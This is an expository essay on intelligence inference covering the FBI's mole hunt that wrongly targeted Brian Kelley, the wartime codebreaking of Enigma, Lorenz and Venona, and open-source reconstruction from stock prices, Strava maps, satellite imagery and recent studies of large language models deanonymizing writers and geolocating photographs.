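Ames's spying did not explain all the CIA's and FBI's losses, so the FBI kept looking for another mole. It settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who had worked on one of the compromised cases. Kelley passed a polygraph. When an FBI man posing as a Russian came to his door and offered to help him escape, Kelley reported the visit. The investigators still thought he was guilty, and some took his calm as a sign that he was a master spy.

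Suppose they were 80 percent sure of his guilt before the visit. A wary spy might suspect a trap and report the visit half the time, while an innocent officer would report it 95 percent of the time. Like a clean inspection in Iraq, his report should have lowered their confidence a little, to 68 percent.

The actual spy was Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence officer. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had focused from the outset on "the wrong suspect at the wrong agency". According to CBS News' *FBI's Blind Eye Aided Spy*, the bureau had an "almost blind trust" in its own people, which helped Hanssen spy for more than two decades. If investigators assign zero probability to the group that includes the spy, no evidence can raise it, and evidence against the spy makes someone else look guilty. The FBI thus trusted its own staff too much and suspected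 Kelley too much in the same investigation, and it recommended prosecuting him.

In 2000 the FBI paid a former KGB officer about $7 million for a file on the mole. The file included a recording of the mole's voice and a bag he had handled, which the FBI could check for itself. That mattered because the KGB had run the mole, so the file could have been a plant. FBI agents who expected to hear Kelley on the recording recognized Hanssen instead, and Hanssen's fingerprints were on the bag. They arrested him in February 2001.

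The Russians had been too suspicious of Hanssen as well. Police1 reports that he approached a Russian agent in a parking garage in 1993 and tried to hand over classified documents. The Russians feared a trap and filed a formal protest with the American government, but the resulting investigation did not identify him.

### How far to reason about the opponent's reasoning

An analyst who receives a true report from a defector may believe him. A more careful analyst considers that the KGB might give away true facts to build trust. A still more careful one considers that the KGB expects this suspicion and might add a few mistakes to make the defector look natural. Each step can reverse the previous conclusion, and none adds a new fact about the defector.

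As in Crawford's model of lying, another step of reasoning helps only if the analyst has some idea of how far ahead the opponent is thinking. MI5's plan to use a deliberately clumsy agent failed because it depended on the Germans noticing the agent's blunders, and they never did. In 1993 the Russians imagined a trap more elaborate than anything the Americans were attempting.

An analyst can sensibly stop re-examining the existing evidence on finding nothing more in it that one hypothesis explains better than the other. A new source is then more useful than further thought about the same reports, preferably one that the opponent cannot influence. Ames's bank records were such a source, since the KGB could decide what a false defector would say but did not keep those records. Castro's service wrote its double agents' reports, but it could not stop Aspillaga, another such source, from driving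 to Austria to defect.

Masterman worried that the Germans might have fooled the British in the same way. He thought it complacent to assume that the Germans were stupid, because they seemed at least as good at the craft. He suggested that they failed because their officers acted out of self-interest and because spying inside an enemy country in wartime is very difficult. Norman Holmes Pearson, who worked in American counterespionage during the war, writes in a foreword to the book that the German intelligence records the Allies captured gave the British no reason to doubt their success.

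### Spies nobody caught

Few services get to read their opponent's files like that. Robarge says "Sasha" was the only known Soviet penetration of the CIA under Angleton, but that count would leave out any undetected spies. The known cases may also make spies look more careless than they usually are, because a spy who never deposits the money in a bank is harder to catch.

Two independent lists of spies can be used to roughly estimate how many remain unknown. Suppose a defector names 12 spies and decrypted cables identify 10, with 6 names on both lists. The cables contain half of the defector's names, so if they are equally likely to reveal any spy, they reveal about half of all the spies. The total is then about 20, and because the two lists together contain 16 names, about 4 spies remain unknown. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. But a spy who is careful enough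 to escape one source will often escape the other, so the true number is probably higher.

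## Codebreaking records of Enigma, Lorenz and Venona

Decrypted cables exposed many Soviet spies in wartime America. American codebreakers could read those cables because a Soviet factory had printed some pages of supposedly unique key twice. British codebreakers had exploited German mistakes in much the same way during the war. This work is a good test of inference because the codebreakers usually had the enciphered messages already and only needed to work out their meaning.

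### Enigma's settings and its flaw

The German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine with a keyboard and a panel of lamps. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard, which usually swapped ten pairs of letters, and then through three wheels, each of which replaced every letter with another. A reflector sent the current back through the wheels and plugboard by a different path to light the lamp for the enciphered letter. The right-hand wheel moved one step with every key press, so the substitution kept changing. A recipient with the same settings typed in the ciphertext and got the message back.

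The German army's Enigma used three wheels chosen from a set of five, which gave 60 possible orders. With 17,576 starting positions and about 150 trillion ways to connect the plugboard, there were about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings in total. That is about 67 bits of uncertainty, so by Shannon's formula about 21 letters of ciphertext should in principle be enough to identify the right setting. Enigma's security therefore depended on how long the search would take.

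Enigma could never encipher a letter as itself, because the current always came back by a different path. Codebreakers used this flaw to test a crib, a guess at part of the original message. If they expected a report to contain WETTER, the German for "weather", and the ciphertext included QETWRTELKTPE, they slid the crib along the ciphertext and rejected any position where a letter fell opposite itself.

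| Crib starts at letter | Ciphertext opposite WETTER | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | QETWRT | Rejected (E, T) |
| 2 | ETWRTE | Possible |
| 3 | TWRTEL | Rejected (T, E) |
| 4 | WRTELK | Rejected (W, T) |
| 5 | RTELKT | Possible |
| 6 | TELKTP | Rejected (E) |
| 7 | ELKTPE | Rejected (T) |

This invented ciphertext rules out more wrong positions than usual. On average, a six-letter crib remains possible in 79 percent of wrong positions, but a 30-letter crib remains possible in only 31 percent. German habits supplied long cribs. Stations sent routine reports with the same opening phrases day after day. Naval Historical Review notes that naval operators also used Enigma to resend messages they had already sent in simpler dockyard and weather ciphers, which the British could read.

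Operators also chose predictable settings. John Herivel, who worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, guessed that a tired operator who had just set up the machine for the day would leave the wheels roughly where they were for the first message. For a critical period from May 1940, codebreakers relied mainly on this and similar shortcuts to break Enigma.

### How the bombe eliminated settings

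Polish codebreakers led by Marian Rejewski had been reading Enigma since the early 1930s and had built a machine to help. Alan Turing designed a more general machine, the bombe, in 1939, and Gordon Welchman improved it. The bombe checked Enigma settings for contradictions with a crib, a guessed piece of the original message.

In the second position in the table, WETTER stands opposite ETWRTE. Suppose the bombe is testing one wheel order and starting position, and the plugboard connects W to A.

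1. At the first letter W becomes E. If the wheels turn A into G, the plugboard must connect E to G.
2. At the second letter E becomes T. If the wheels turn G into M, the plugboard must connect T to M.
3. At the third letter T becomes W. If the wheels turn M into L, the plugboard must connect W to L.

If an assumption about W's plugboard partner implies that W is connected to both A and L, the assumption is wrong, because W can have only one partner. If every possible partner for W leads to a contradiction, the wheel setting is wrong. The bombe tested all the partners electrically at almost the same moment, so it only had to run through about a million combinations of wheel order and starting position, rather than the 150 trillion plugboard arrangements.

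Some wrong settings pass the test by chance. This crib has three loops like the one above, which would leave roughly 1,600 false candidates out of the million. Codebreakers preferred longer cribs with more loops, and checked the remaining candidates by hand.

### Turing's decibans

The German navy was more careful. It chose its three wheels from eight, which gave 336 possible orders, and its operators took their message settings from a book. Cribs were also scarce. *Bigrams, Trigrams and Naval Enigma* reports that only two people in 1939 thought naval Enigma could be broken. Frank Birch, the head of the German naval section, believed it could be broken because it had to be, and Turing believed it because breaking it would be so interesting.

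Turing invented Banburismus, a statistical method for ruling out most wheel orders before anyone used a bombe. It was named after the town of Banbury, where printers made the paper sheets for it. If two messages had passed through some of the same wheel positions, codebreakers could line them up so that letters enciphered at the same position stood opposite each other. Opposite letters then matched whenever the original German letters did, about 1 time in 17, compared with about 1 time in 26 in a wrong alignment.

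Turing measured the evidence in decibans. A piece of evidence scores ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so ten decibans multiply the odds by ten and three roughly double them:

- a match scores 10 log₁₀ (26/17) ≈ +1.85
- a mismatch scores 10 log₁₀ [(16/17)/(25/26)] ≈ −0.09

This turns multiplying odds into addition, which clerks could do quickly. Suppose 51 alignments are equally likely, and one of them gives an overlap of 100 letters with ten matches, four of them in a row. Turing's section counted four in a row as eight because whole German words tend to repeat, so the ten matches count as 14.

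| Evidence | Decibans |
|---|---|
| Starting odds of 1 to 50 | −17.0 |
| 14 matches | +25.8 |
| 86 mismatches | −8.0 |
| Total | +0.8 |

The odds are now 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55 percent. Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that Britain kept secret for decades, uses the same kind of reasoning on other ciphers.

Sale explains in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* how codebreakers used correct alignments to identify the wheels. Each wheel had a notch that made its neighbor turn, and the notches were at different letters on different wheels. If the alignments showed no turn within a range of letters, a wheel with its notch in that range could not be the right-hand wheel. Identifying the right-hand and middle wheels reduced the possible wheel orders from 336 to six.

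### The ten months without U-boat messages

Banburismus did not work until the British knew the tables that disguised the message settings, and captured papers helped them learn those tables. Commandos took some naval Enigma keys in a raid on Norway's Lofoten islands in March 1941. The Royal Navy seized more from weather ships and a submarine that spring and summer, and Bletchley Park was soon reading naval messages quickly enough to steer convoys away from U-boats.

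On February 1, 1942, the Atlantic U-boats switched to a version of Enigma with a fourth wheel. Bletchley Park could no longer read their messages, and did not read them regularly again until December. According to Naval Historical Review, 129 ships were sunk in June, 136 in July and 117 in August. Those losses had other causes too, since German codebreakers were reading British naval ciphers at the time, and the United States, which had only recently entered the war, was slow to organize convoys off its coast.

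The British still had Turing, Banburismus and the bombes, but the extra wheel multiplied the bombes' work by up to 26, and there were too few reliable cribs. They regained access through another capture in October 1942, when British sailors boarded the sinking U-559 and recovered its codebook for short weather reports, which supplied cribs. Two of the sailors drowned during the recovery. The British also found that U-boats sent these reports with the fourth wheel in a position that made the machine behave like the old one. They could still read the traffic only intermittently until fast four-wheel bombes became available in 1943.

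The intercepted messages contained enough information to be decrypted. In 2006, volunteers used a program on networked home computers to solve a U-boat message from November 1942 without a crib. In principle, a much faster reasoner could therefore have prevented the blackout.

### Reconstructing the Lorenz machine

The German army used a different device for its most senior commanders, the Lorenz machine, which the British called Tunny. It worked on teleprinter code, in which each letter is a row of five dots or crosses. The machine generated a stream of key letters and added them to the message symbol by symbol, so that two equal symbols gave a dot and two different ones gave a cross. Adding the same key again restored the message.

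If an operator uses the same key twice with this kind of cipher, adding the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves the sum of the two messages. Tutte's *FISH and I* describes how a codebreaker separates them. The codebreaker guesses that one message contains a likely word, such as LONDON, and works out what the other message would then contain. If the result is IMPENE, the other message probably contains "impenetrability", and the remaining letters of that word reveal more of the first message.

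On August 30, 1941, a Lorenz operator sent a message of about 4,000 letters from Vienna to Athens, then sent it again with the same machine settings, which he announced both times as HQIBPEXEZMUG. Because the settings were the same, the British could add the two intercepts together to cancel the key, which left the sum of the two plaintexts. The operator typed the message by hand with different spacing, mistakes and corrections, so by the end the two versions were more than a hundred letters out of step. Identical versions would have added up to all dots, which would have been useless to the British. Because the versions were out of step, the British could use the one that was further ahead to predict what came next in the other.

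John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, needed about ten days to recover both texts. The method does not show which text belongs to which ciphertext, but Tiltman recalls in *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution* that he settled this when he reached the end of the shorter text. He subtracted the message from the ciphertext to get 3,976 letters of pure key.

The research section then made no obvious progress for about four months, until Bill Tutte, a young mathematician, received a copy. He had learned to write a text out in rows of equal length and look for repeats in the columns. He didn't expect much from trying this, but he wanted to look busy. The operators' announced settings used 25 different letters in eleven of the twelve places and 23 in the last, so he took the first of the five streams of dots and crosses and wrote it out in rows of 25 × 23 = 575 symbols.

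The columns showed nothing unusual, but Tutte noticed many repeats along a diagonal, which suggested rows of 574. Those worked better, and rows of 41, a factor of 574, worked better still. He concluded that the stream was the sum of two patterns, one from a wheel with 41 positions that moved at every letter and the other from a wheel with 43 that sometimes stood still. His colleagues helped him work out the rest of the machine, which had twelve wheels. The British first saw one of these machines in 1945.

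Others thought Tutte had been undeservedly lucky to notice the diagonal, but he pointed out that if he had missed it, he would presumably have tried the other streams in turn, and the method would have worked on the fifth, where one wheel really did have 23 positions. He also thought the break had depended on the Germans making two mistakes. The long repeated message supplied the key, and badly chosen patterns on the irregular wheels made the repeats visible. By the time the British recovered another thousand letters of key in early 1942, the Germans had corrected the patterns, so the method failed. The British broke the cipher again because an operator sent two messages with almost identical settings.

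Later in 1942 the Germans stopped announcing the wheel settings. Tutte found a statistical way to recover the settings of two wheels, provided the British already knew the wheel patterns. His method compared a message with those two wheels in all 41 × 31 = 1,271 relative positions. In the right position, the message and the wheels agreed in up to 55 percent of places, instead of the 50 percent expected by chance. At 55 percent, a message of 4,000 letters has 200 extra agreements, which is more than six standard deviations above chance. A message of 400 letters has only 20, and about 29 of the wrong positions would do as well by chance. Counting by hand would have taken far too long, so Post Office engineers built Colossus, an early electronic computer, to do it. Ten of these machines were working by May 1945.

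A better design helped protect another German teleprinter cipher, which the British called Sturgeon. Tutte says that Bletchley Park found out how the machine worked but could not think of a way to use that knowledge to read messages. This failure was partly due to a decision to concentrate on the army's Tunny.

### Venona and the duplicated pads

Soviet diplomats and spies used a stronger system. A clerk replaced words and phrases with numbers from a codebook, then added numbers from a one-time pad without carrying, so that 7 + 8 gave 5. Such a pad provides the perfect secrecy described earlier if it is used only once.

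But the Soviet organization that made the pads produced about 35,000 duplicate pages under the pressure of the German advance on Moscow, according to the Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*. Hatch's *Venona* (2022) treats wartime pressure as only the probable reason. The duplicates went to widely separated users, so no clerk could have noticed that another office had the same page.

American codebreakers began sorting the cables in February 1943. That October they used punched-card machines to compare the first and last five groups of digits in 10,000 trade messages, which make about 50 million pairs. They found that some pairs had the same key. NSA (1995), a once-secret history, dates the discovery to about October 15. Cecil Phillips, one of the codebreakers, thought the same search on messages from a year later would have found nothing.

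Subtracting one message from another enciphered with the same key removed the pad, as with Lorenz, but left the difference between two unknown codebook numbers. If the enciphered groups are 7577 and 6751, subtracting without borrowing gives 1826, which is also the difference between the two code numbers. The codebreakers had to build up the codebook by guessing common words. In November 1944 they learned that KGB messages included an unenciphered group from the pad, which made matching pages easier to find. Meredith Gardner, the linguist who reconstructed the codebook, began reading parts of KGB messages in the second half of 1946.

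NSA's *Venona Story* gives the share of messages that the Americans could read, often only in part:

| Messages to Moscow | Share readable |
|---|---|
| KGB New York, 1942 | 1.8% |
| KGB New York, 1943 | 15% |
| KGB New York, 1944 | 49% |
| KGB Washington, 1945 | 1.5% |

The differences mostly reflect how many duplicated pages each office used. The project ran until 1980 and produced about 3,000 translations. They helped identify Klaus Fuchs, who had given the Soviet Union atomic secrets, and Julius Rosenberg. The codebreakers marked gaps in the translations as either "unrecovered" or "unrecoverable". They might have been able to read unrecovered text with more material or more work. Unrecoverable text was enciphered with pages that the Soviets had used only once, so no analyst can read it from the cables alone.

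Decrypting the Venona messages did not always reveal who they were about, because they referred to people by cover names, some of which appear only a few times. One atomic spy, "Pers", was still unidentified when the NSA wrote its account.

### Why Germany kept trusting Enigma

The Germans had reasons to suspect that Enigma had been broken. Convoys avoided waiting U-boats, and Allied aircraft found supply ships in empty parts of the ocean. Ratcliff, a historian of wartime codebreaking, writes that the Germans investigated their ciphers many times and certified them as secure each time.

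The Germans believed Enigma was secure partly because of a misleading calculation. Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, blames their faith in numbers and neglect of how cipher machines worked in practice. There were 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings, too many to try one at a time, but the bombe rejected huge groups of them together. The total was therefore a poor guide to how long an intelligent search would take.

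The investigators also accepted that the enemy would capture machines and lists of keys, but assumed this would expose messages only until the next key change. They could attribute many losses to spies, radar and radio direction-finding, and the British encouraged such explanations. Before attacking a ship they had located through Enigma, for example, the British often flew an aircraft within sight of its crew.

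Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that the enemy is reading Enigma, and each suspicious incident is twice as likely if the enemy is reading it. One incident raises the probability to about 10 percent, which may seem low enough to dismiss. Five independent incidents raise it to about 63 percent, but an investigator who returns to the original 5 percent after closing each case will never get above about 10 percent.

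German cipher experts did not all agree that Enigma was secure, and historians have not studied every relevant file. The navy added a fourth wheel, which suggests that it was not completely confident. But a precaution that kept the basic machine in use was much cheaper than replacing many thousands of machines during a war, which may have made it more attractive to conclude that Enigma was secure.

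The British missed a similar breach for much of 1942, when the Germans were reading one of the British convoy ciphers. They eventually found clear evidence of it in decrypted German messages. Their own codebreaking success also made them more careful. *Misplaced trust in signal security*, Times Higher Education's review of Ratcliff's book, reports that the Allies set up specialist teams to attack their own ciphers and look for errors in their own traffic.

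### Talent, mistakes, machines and captures

Talent clearly mattered. Sale's *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* quotes the judgment that if anyone was indispensable to the naval Enigma work, it was Turing. The Lorenz key went unsolved for months in a section full of capable people before Tutte looked at it.

But in all three cases the concealer had made a serious mistake, and once it stopped, the same codebreakers often failed. Their failures against the four-wheel Enigma, the corrected Lorenz patterns and the Soviet pad pages used only once show this more clearly than their successes. The mistakes also had different sources. Enigma's reflector was a design flaw that even perfect operators could not have corrected, the Lorenz message of August 1941 was one man's carelessness, and the duplicate Soviet pads came from a factory.

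The British could not have read naval Enigma as early as they did without captured material. Such material played no part in Tutte's reconstruction of the Lorenz machine or in the main Venona breakthroughs. A partly burned KGB codebook, which the Germans took from a Soviet consulate in 1941, became useful only after 1953, when another breakthrough showed which messages it fitted. Machines mattered most for speed. Without Colossus, the British would still have known how Lorenz worked, but they would have read far fewer messages in time to use them.

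A better analyst would probably have found the structure of Lorenz sooner and might have read Sturgeon. Extra skill would have made no difference for pad pages used only once. These cases also overstate how often codebreaking works, because ciphers that resisted attack get less attention from historians. For example, American codebreakers also had Soviet intelligence messages from 1939 to 1941, and the New York messages remain unread.

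### Whether a disciplined concealer would leave fewer mistakes

Discipline helps, but it is hard to maintain when traffic is heavy. If operators make an exploitable mistake in 1 of every 10,000 messages, a network that sends 1,000 messages a day gives the enemy an opening about every ten days. In 1942 the Germans began putting nonsense at the start of Lorenz messages to make cribs harder to use. The British were working on a slow way around this when, on September 5, an operator sent two messages with the same key.

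Software can greatly reduce such mistakes because it chooses keys without favoring easy ones and can block the reuse of a key. If it lowered the error rate to 1 in 10 million, the same network would make a mistake about once in 27 years. Knowing the opening phrases of messages would no longer help codebreakers much either, since designers of modern ciphers assume that the enemy knows some of the text.

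Automation also repeats a hidden mistake everywhere. From 2006 to 2008, a programming error in Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, left its encryption software choosing from only 32,768 keys of each common type. Users could follow the instructions and still have a weak key, as Soviet clerks could with their duplicated pads. Careful operation also doesn't fix a flaw in the cipher's mathematics, such as the one Claude found in HAWK.

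A disciplined and automated concealer would therefore probably make fewer mistakes, but some could be larger. An AI system that attacked its own side's ciphers, as the Allied teams did, might find many of these mistakes before an enemy could. But it could not protect messages the enemy had already copied. The KGB learned of the American work on its cables from spies, including Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who received summaries of the translations. By then the Americans already had the cables, and their codebreakers went on reading them for another three decades.

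## Reconstructions from open sources

Analysts can find secrets in material that nobody protected because each piece seemed harmless. In mosaic inference, they combine records that share a place, time or habit until few explanations fit them all. The records can be share prices, exercise maps or holiday photographs, and AI systems can now do much of this work.

### Alchian and the price of lithium

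In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He and his colleagues wondered what fuel the government was using in its new hydrogen bomb, and a physicist who knew refused to tell them. Alchian looked up which companies produced the likely materials, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's shares had soared. He circulated a memo naming lithium, and the head of RAND told him to withdraw it.

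The memo is lost. Newhard rebuilt the analysis from stock prices printed in old newspapers in *The stock market speaks* (2014). The United States first tested a lithium-fueled bomb on March 1, 1954. In the two months before the test, Lithium Corp.'s stock rose from $5.125 to $8.875, or 73 percent. It gained 461 percent over the year, while three other metal producers gained between 61 and 64 percent. Struby confirmed the finding with more rigorous tests in *Explosive returns* (2024), although the results depended somewhat on which earlier period he used to define normal returns.

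A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose Alchian thought the four materials equally likely, and that the fuel producer's stock had a 50 percent chance of a jump like this one, because of leaks or government orders, while any other producer's had a 5 percent chance. Lithium Corp.'s rise then favors lithium over beryllium by 10 to 1. The lack of a similar rise in the beryllium producer's stock favors lithium by a further 0.95/0.5, or 1.9 to 1. Together, these give a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1 for lithium over each rival, which raises the probability of lithium from 25 percent to 19/22, or about 86 percent.

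Alchian later recalled that the share price rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test. But according to Newhard's figures, it ended December slightly below its level of the previous January and did not reach $13 until three weeks after the test. Lithium was also an obvious candidate, since *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that it might be used in hydrogen bombs. The same article predicted that demand for lithium would grow because it is a source of tritium, another bomb ingredient, so a rising share price could not show whether the government wanted lithium for the bomb itself or for making tritium.

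Newhard thinks the rise before the test suggests that people with inside information were buying. If so, Alchian had found a market where they were unintentionally revealing the secret through their purchases.

### How harmless facts combine

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite a well-known result by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, that postal code, sex and date of birth are enough to single out 87 percent of Americans. Rough arithmetic shows why. If people's ages range over 80 years, there are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. In a postal district of 8,000 people spread evenly over those combinations, the chance that nobody else shares a given resident's combination is

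(1 − 1/58,400)^7,999 ≈ 87 percent.

None of the three facts is secret, and anyone with a medical record without a name and a voter list with names can use them to match the two. Places and times work the same way. Another study that Lermen and colleagues cite found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

Facts that tend to go together, such as living in Alaska and owning a snowmobile, narrow the search less.

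### Strava's map

Strava, an app for recording runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of its users' activity, drawn from 13 trillion GPS points and without names. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian conflict analyst, noticed that American military bases stood out on it. Fortune (2018) explained that the map was hard to interpret in Europe and North America, where many people record their exercise. In a war zone, almost nobody but soldiers and aid workers was likely to own an expensive fitness tracker, so a bright loop in an empty desert probably followed the inside of a perimeter fence.

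Removing names did not hide the bases, because the tracks revealed their locations regardless of who had made them. Combining many users' tracks did not help either in places with few users. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) pointed out that a single soldier's patrol path could appear on the map. Other data on Strava's website could connect tracks to people. Wired reported a researcher's claim that he had used this data to follow a French soldier from an overseas deployment to his home.

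The map added evidence of how people used the bases, such as which buildings were occupied and which roads patrols took. It revealed fewer unknown bases than the headlines implied. Many of the sites were already public knowledge, and most were visible in satellite pictures.

The Pentagon responded in August 2018 by banning location-sharing features on devices in operational areas. But in 2024 the newspaper Le Monde tracked bodyguards of the French, American and Russian presidents through their Strava accounts.

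### Watching the Russian army gather

Anyone with an internet connection could watch much of Russia's build-up around Ukraine. In the spring of 2021, Russians posted videos of trains loaded with tanks. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of Russian investigators, read the numbers on the wagons and looked them up in a freight-tracking database to learn where the trains were going. Russia announced a withdrawal that April, though it left much of the equipment behind.

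In November 2021 commercial satellite pictures showed hundreds of vehicles near Yelnya, about 250 km from Ukraine. Analysts linked them to an army normally based in Siberia. Early in 2022, videos showed trains from the Russian Far East arriving in Belarus. By mid-February satellites had photographed field hospitals and a military bridge over a river just north of the Ukrainian border. On February 15 Russia said some units were going home and released a video of tanks leaving Crimea, but observers could see other units still moving toward the border.

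On the night Russia invaded Ukraine, Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues at the Middlebury Institute in California were watching Google Maps. At about 3:15 a.m. local time, it showed a traffic jam on the road from the Russian city of Belgorod to Ukraine. The jam began exactly where a radar satellite had shown a column of armored vehicles the day before. Lewis thought the signal probably came from the phones of civilian drivers held up by the column. Putin announced the invasion more than two hours later. There were few innocent explanations for a jam at that hour and a parked column in the same place, although roadworks could have explained the jam alone and an exercise could have explained the column.

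These sources established where large amounts of equipment were, what kinds of equipment were there, which units much of it belonged to and roughly when it moved. They gave a less reliable count of soldiers, because parked tanks look much the same whether their crews are in nearby tents or still at home. They showed that by mid-February Russia could attack at short notice, and later that a column was moving a few hours before dawn on February 24.

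The pictures did not show what Putin had decided, and people looking at them drew different conclusions. In January the American analyst Michael Kofman thought a large Russian operation was likely. That month the Centre for Defence Strategies, a Kyiv research group led by a former defense minister, argued from open sources that Russia was unlikely to try to seize most of Ukraine in the near future because it had gathered too few troops. The group was right that the force was too small but, like French intelligence, wrongly assumed that Putin saw the difficulties. Doubters could also point to the spring of 2021, when similar pictures had not been followed by war. American and British officials were more confident partly because they had secret sources on the plan itself.

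### Naming anonymous writers

Until recently, unmasking an anonymous writer took a skilled investigator many hours. Lermen and colleagues tested whether large language models could do it cheaply. They tried to match 987 people's LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew the correct matches because the users had linked the two accounts themselves. Before the test, they removed the links, names and other direct identifiers.

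One model summarized what each account revealed about its owner. A program then shortlisted the 100 most similar accounts for each LinkedIn profile. A second model picked the best match or declined to choose, and a third rated how confident it was in that match. At 99 percent precision, meaning that 99 percent of the proposed matches were correct, the system reached a recall of 45.1 percent, meaning that it correctly matched 45.1 percent of the people who had a true match. At the same precision, shortlisting by similarity alone reached a recall of 4.4 percent, and an older statistical method, adapted from one that had unmasked Netflix customers, reached 0.1 percent.

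People are much easier to identify when they have written more. In a harder test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. At 90 percent precision, they matched the accounts for 3.1 percent of users whose two accounts had one film in common and 48.1 percent of those with ten or more.

The people in the main test had advertised their identities, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden. The difference can be large. In a later study, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had publicized themselves on Reddit. The best models, with web search, named 47 to 48 percent of them. But when Wen and Li searched for the people behind 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released without names, they could verify only 43 matches,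 or 3.4 percent. Some correct matches may be impossible to verify, so the true figure could be higher.

Wen and Li also found that the models' stated confidence was often a good guide to whether their answers were right. For six of the stronger systems, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent.

### Why false matches multiply

Suppose a system accepts a person's true account 90 percent of the time and accepts a wrong account once in 10,000 comparisons. The person has one true account, but the number of wrong accounts grows with the size of the search.

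| Accounts searched | Expected false matches | Share of accepted matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.9% |

A system can compensate for a larger pool of accounts by requiring stronger evidence for each match, but it then finds fewer people. When Lermen and colleagues enlarged their search from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts and held precision at 90 percent, recall fell from 68 to 55 percent. The drop was small, presumably because many people's posts contain far more identifying detail than a match requires.

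The person may also have no account in the collection. Lermen and colleagues calculate that in one of their Reddit tests the system could still find about 9 percent of matchable people at 90 percent precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That would require the system to name someone wrongly for at most about one in a million of the people without a match. The test included only about 5,000 such people. Even if the system made no errors on them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000, and precision would then be about 1.5 percent.

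In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to link anonymous chatbot conversations to users whose earlier conversations they had. Their test included more people without a match. They allowed the system to wrongly claim to recognize 10 percent of these strangers. It then correctly identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of users in a group of about 30 programmers, but for at most about 10 percent in groups of 500 to 1,500 general users. In the larger groups, with equal numbers of strangers and known users, the system would wrongly claim to recognize about as many people as it correctly identified.

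Famous cases make mosaic inference look more reliable than these measurements do, because people remember the successes. If 100 economists had each picked one of Alchian's four materials at random, about 25 would have been right, and only those 25 would have had a success to report. Few failures become well known, but one did in 2013, when Reddit users comparing photographs of the Boston Marathon bombers accused a missing student who had nothing to do with the attack.

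### Locating photographs

Investigators locate a photograph by comparing details such as road markings, plants and rooflines with maps and other pictures. Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that its models were approaching superhuman ability at this with outdoor photographs. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, tested current models for the investigative group Bellingcat on 52 photographs that had never appeared online. The best models placed more than half of them within 25 km of the correct location, and several models placed at least ten within 1 km. Such estimates can save an investigator days of searching, but they are far too imprecise for choosing a military target.

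How models compare with people depends on the task. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with three champions of GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street photograph was taken. The champions named the correct country 90 to 97 percent of the time, against 91 percent for the best of the models tested, which are now old. The models were worse at explaining their answers. They often picked a place first and then cited details that did not support it or were not in the picture, which makes their work hard to check.

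*GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) lets models move around the scene as players do. None of the 23 models tested matched the experts on rounds from real competitions. But the human score in each round was based on the better of two players' guesses, and many models scored zero because they ran out of moves before answering, so the test understates how well the models recognize places.

Speed may matter more to an intelligence service than beating champions. Anthropic also gave its models sets of documents to assess, with a median length of about 37,000 words per set. A person would need about 2.5 hours just to read that much, while Claude Mythos Preview produced a complete assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic considers these results suggestive rather than a measure of performance in realistic conditions.

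### Planting clues for the public

People trying to conceal something can remove clues or add false ones. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 525 ordinary photographs without famous landmarks. An inexpensive model located 17 percent of the original photographs to within 1 km. Erasing revealing details such as signs reduced this to 11 percent, and replacing them with details that fit a similar-looking place elsewhere reduced it to 2.5 percent. A stronger model's success rate fell from 26 percent to 4 percent, and its typical error grew from 9 km to more than 1,100 km.

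False details were less effective in text. Wen and Li found that inserting them into interviews only halved the models' accuracy. Several models identified the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. Heuer blamed the success of deceptions on this habit of explaining away facts that don't fit, but here it led the models to the right person.

Crude fakes fail when the analyst has another source to compare them with. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a military site near St Petersburg whose image on Yandex Maps, a Russian service, someone had covered with copied squares of forest. The repeated trees looked odd, and other companies' satellite pictures showed the buildings.

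In June 2025, the United States misled public observers by showing them a real flight of bombers. On June 21, amateurs who track aircraft signals and air traffic radio reported that B-2 stealth bombers had left Missouri and were flying west over the Pacific with refueling tankers. News organizations repeated this and suggested the bombers were going to Guam. Seven other B-2s had flown east with almost no radio contact, and they bombed Iran's nuclear sites that night. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that the westbound group had been a decoy.

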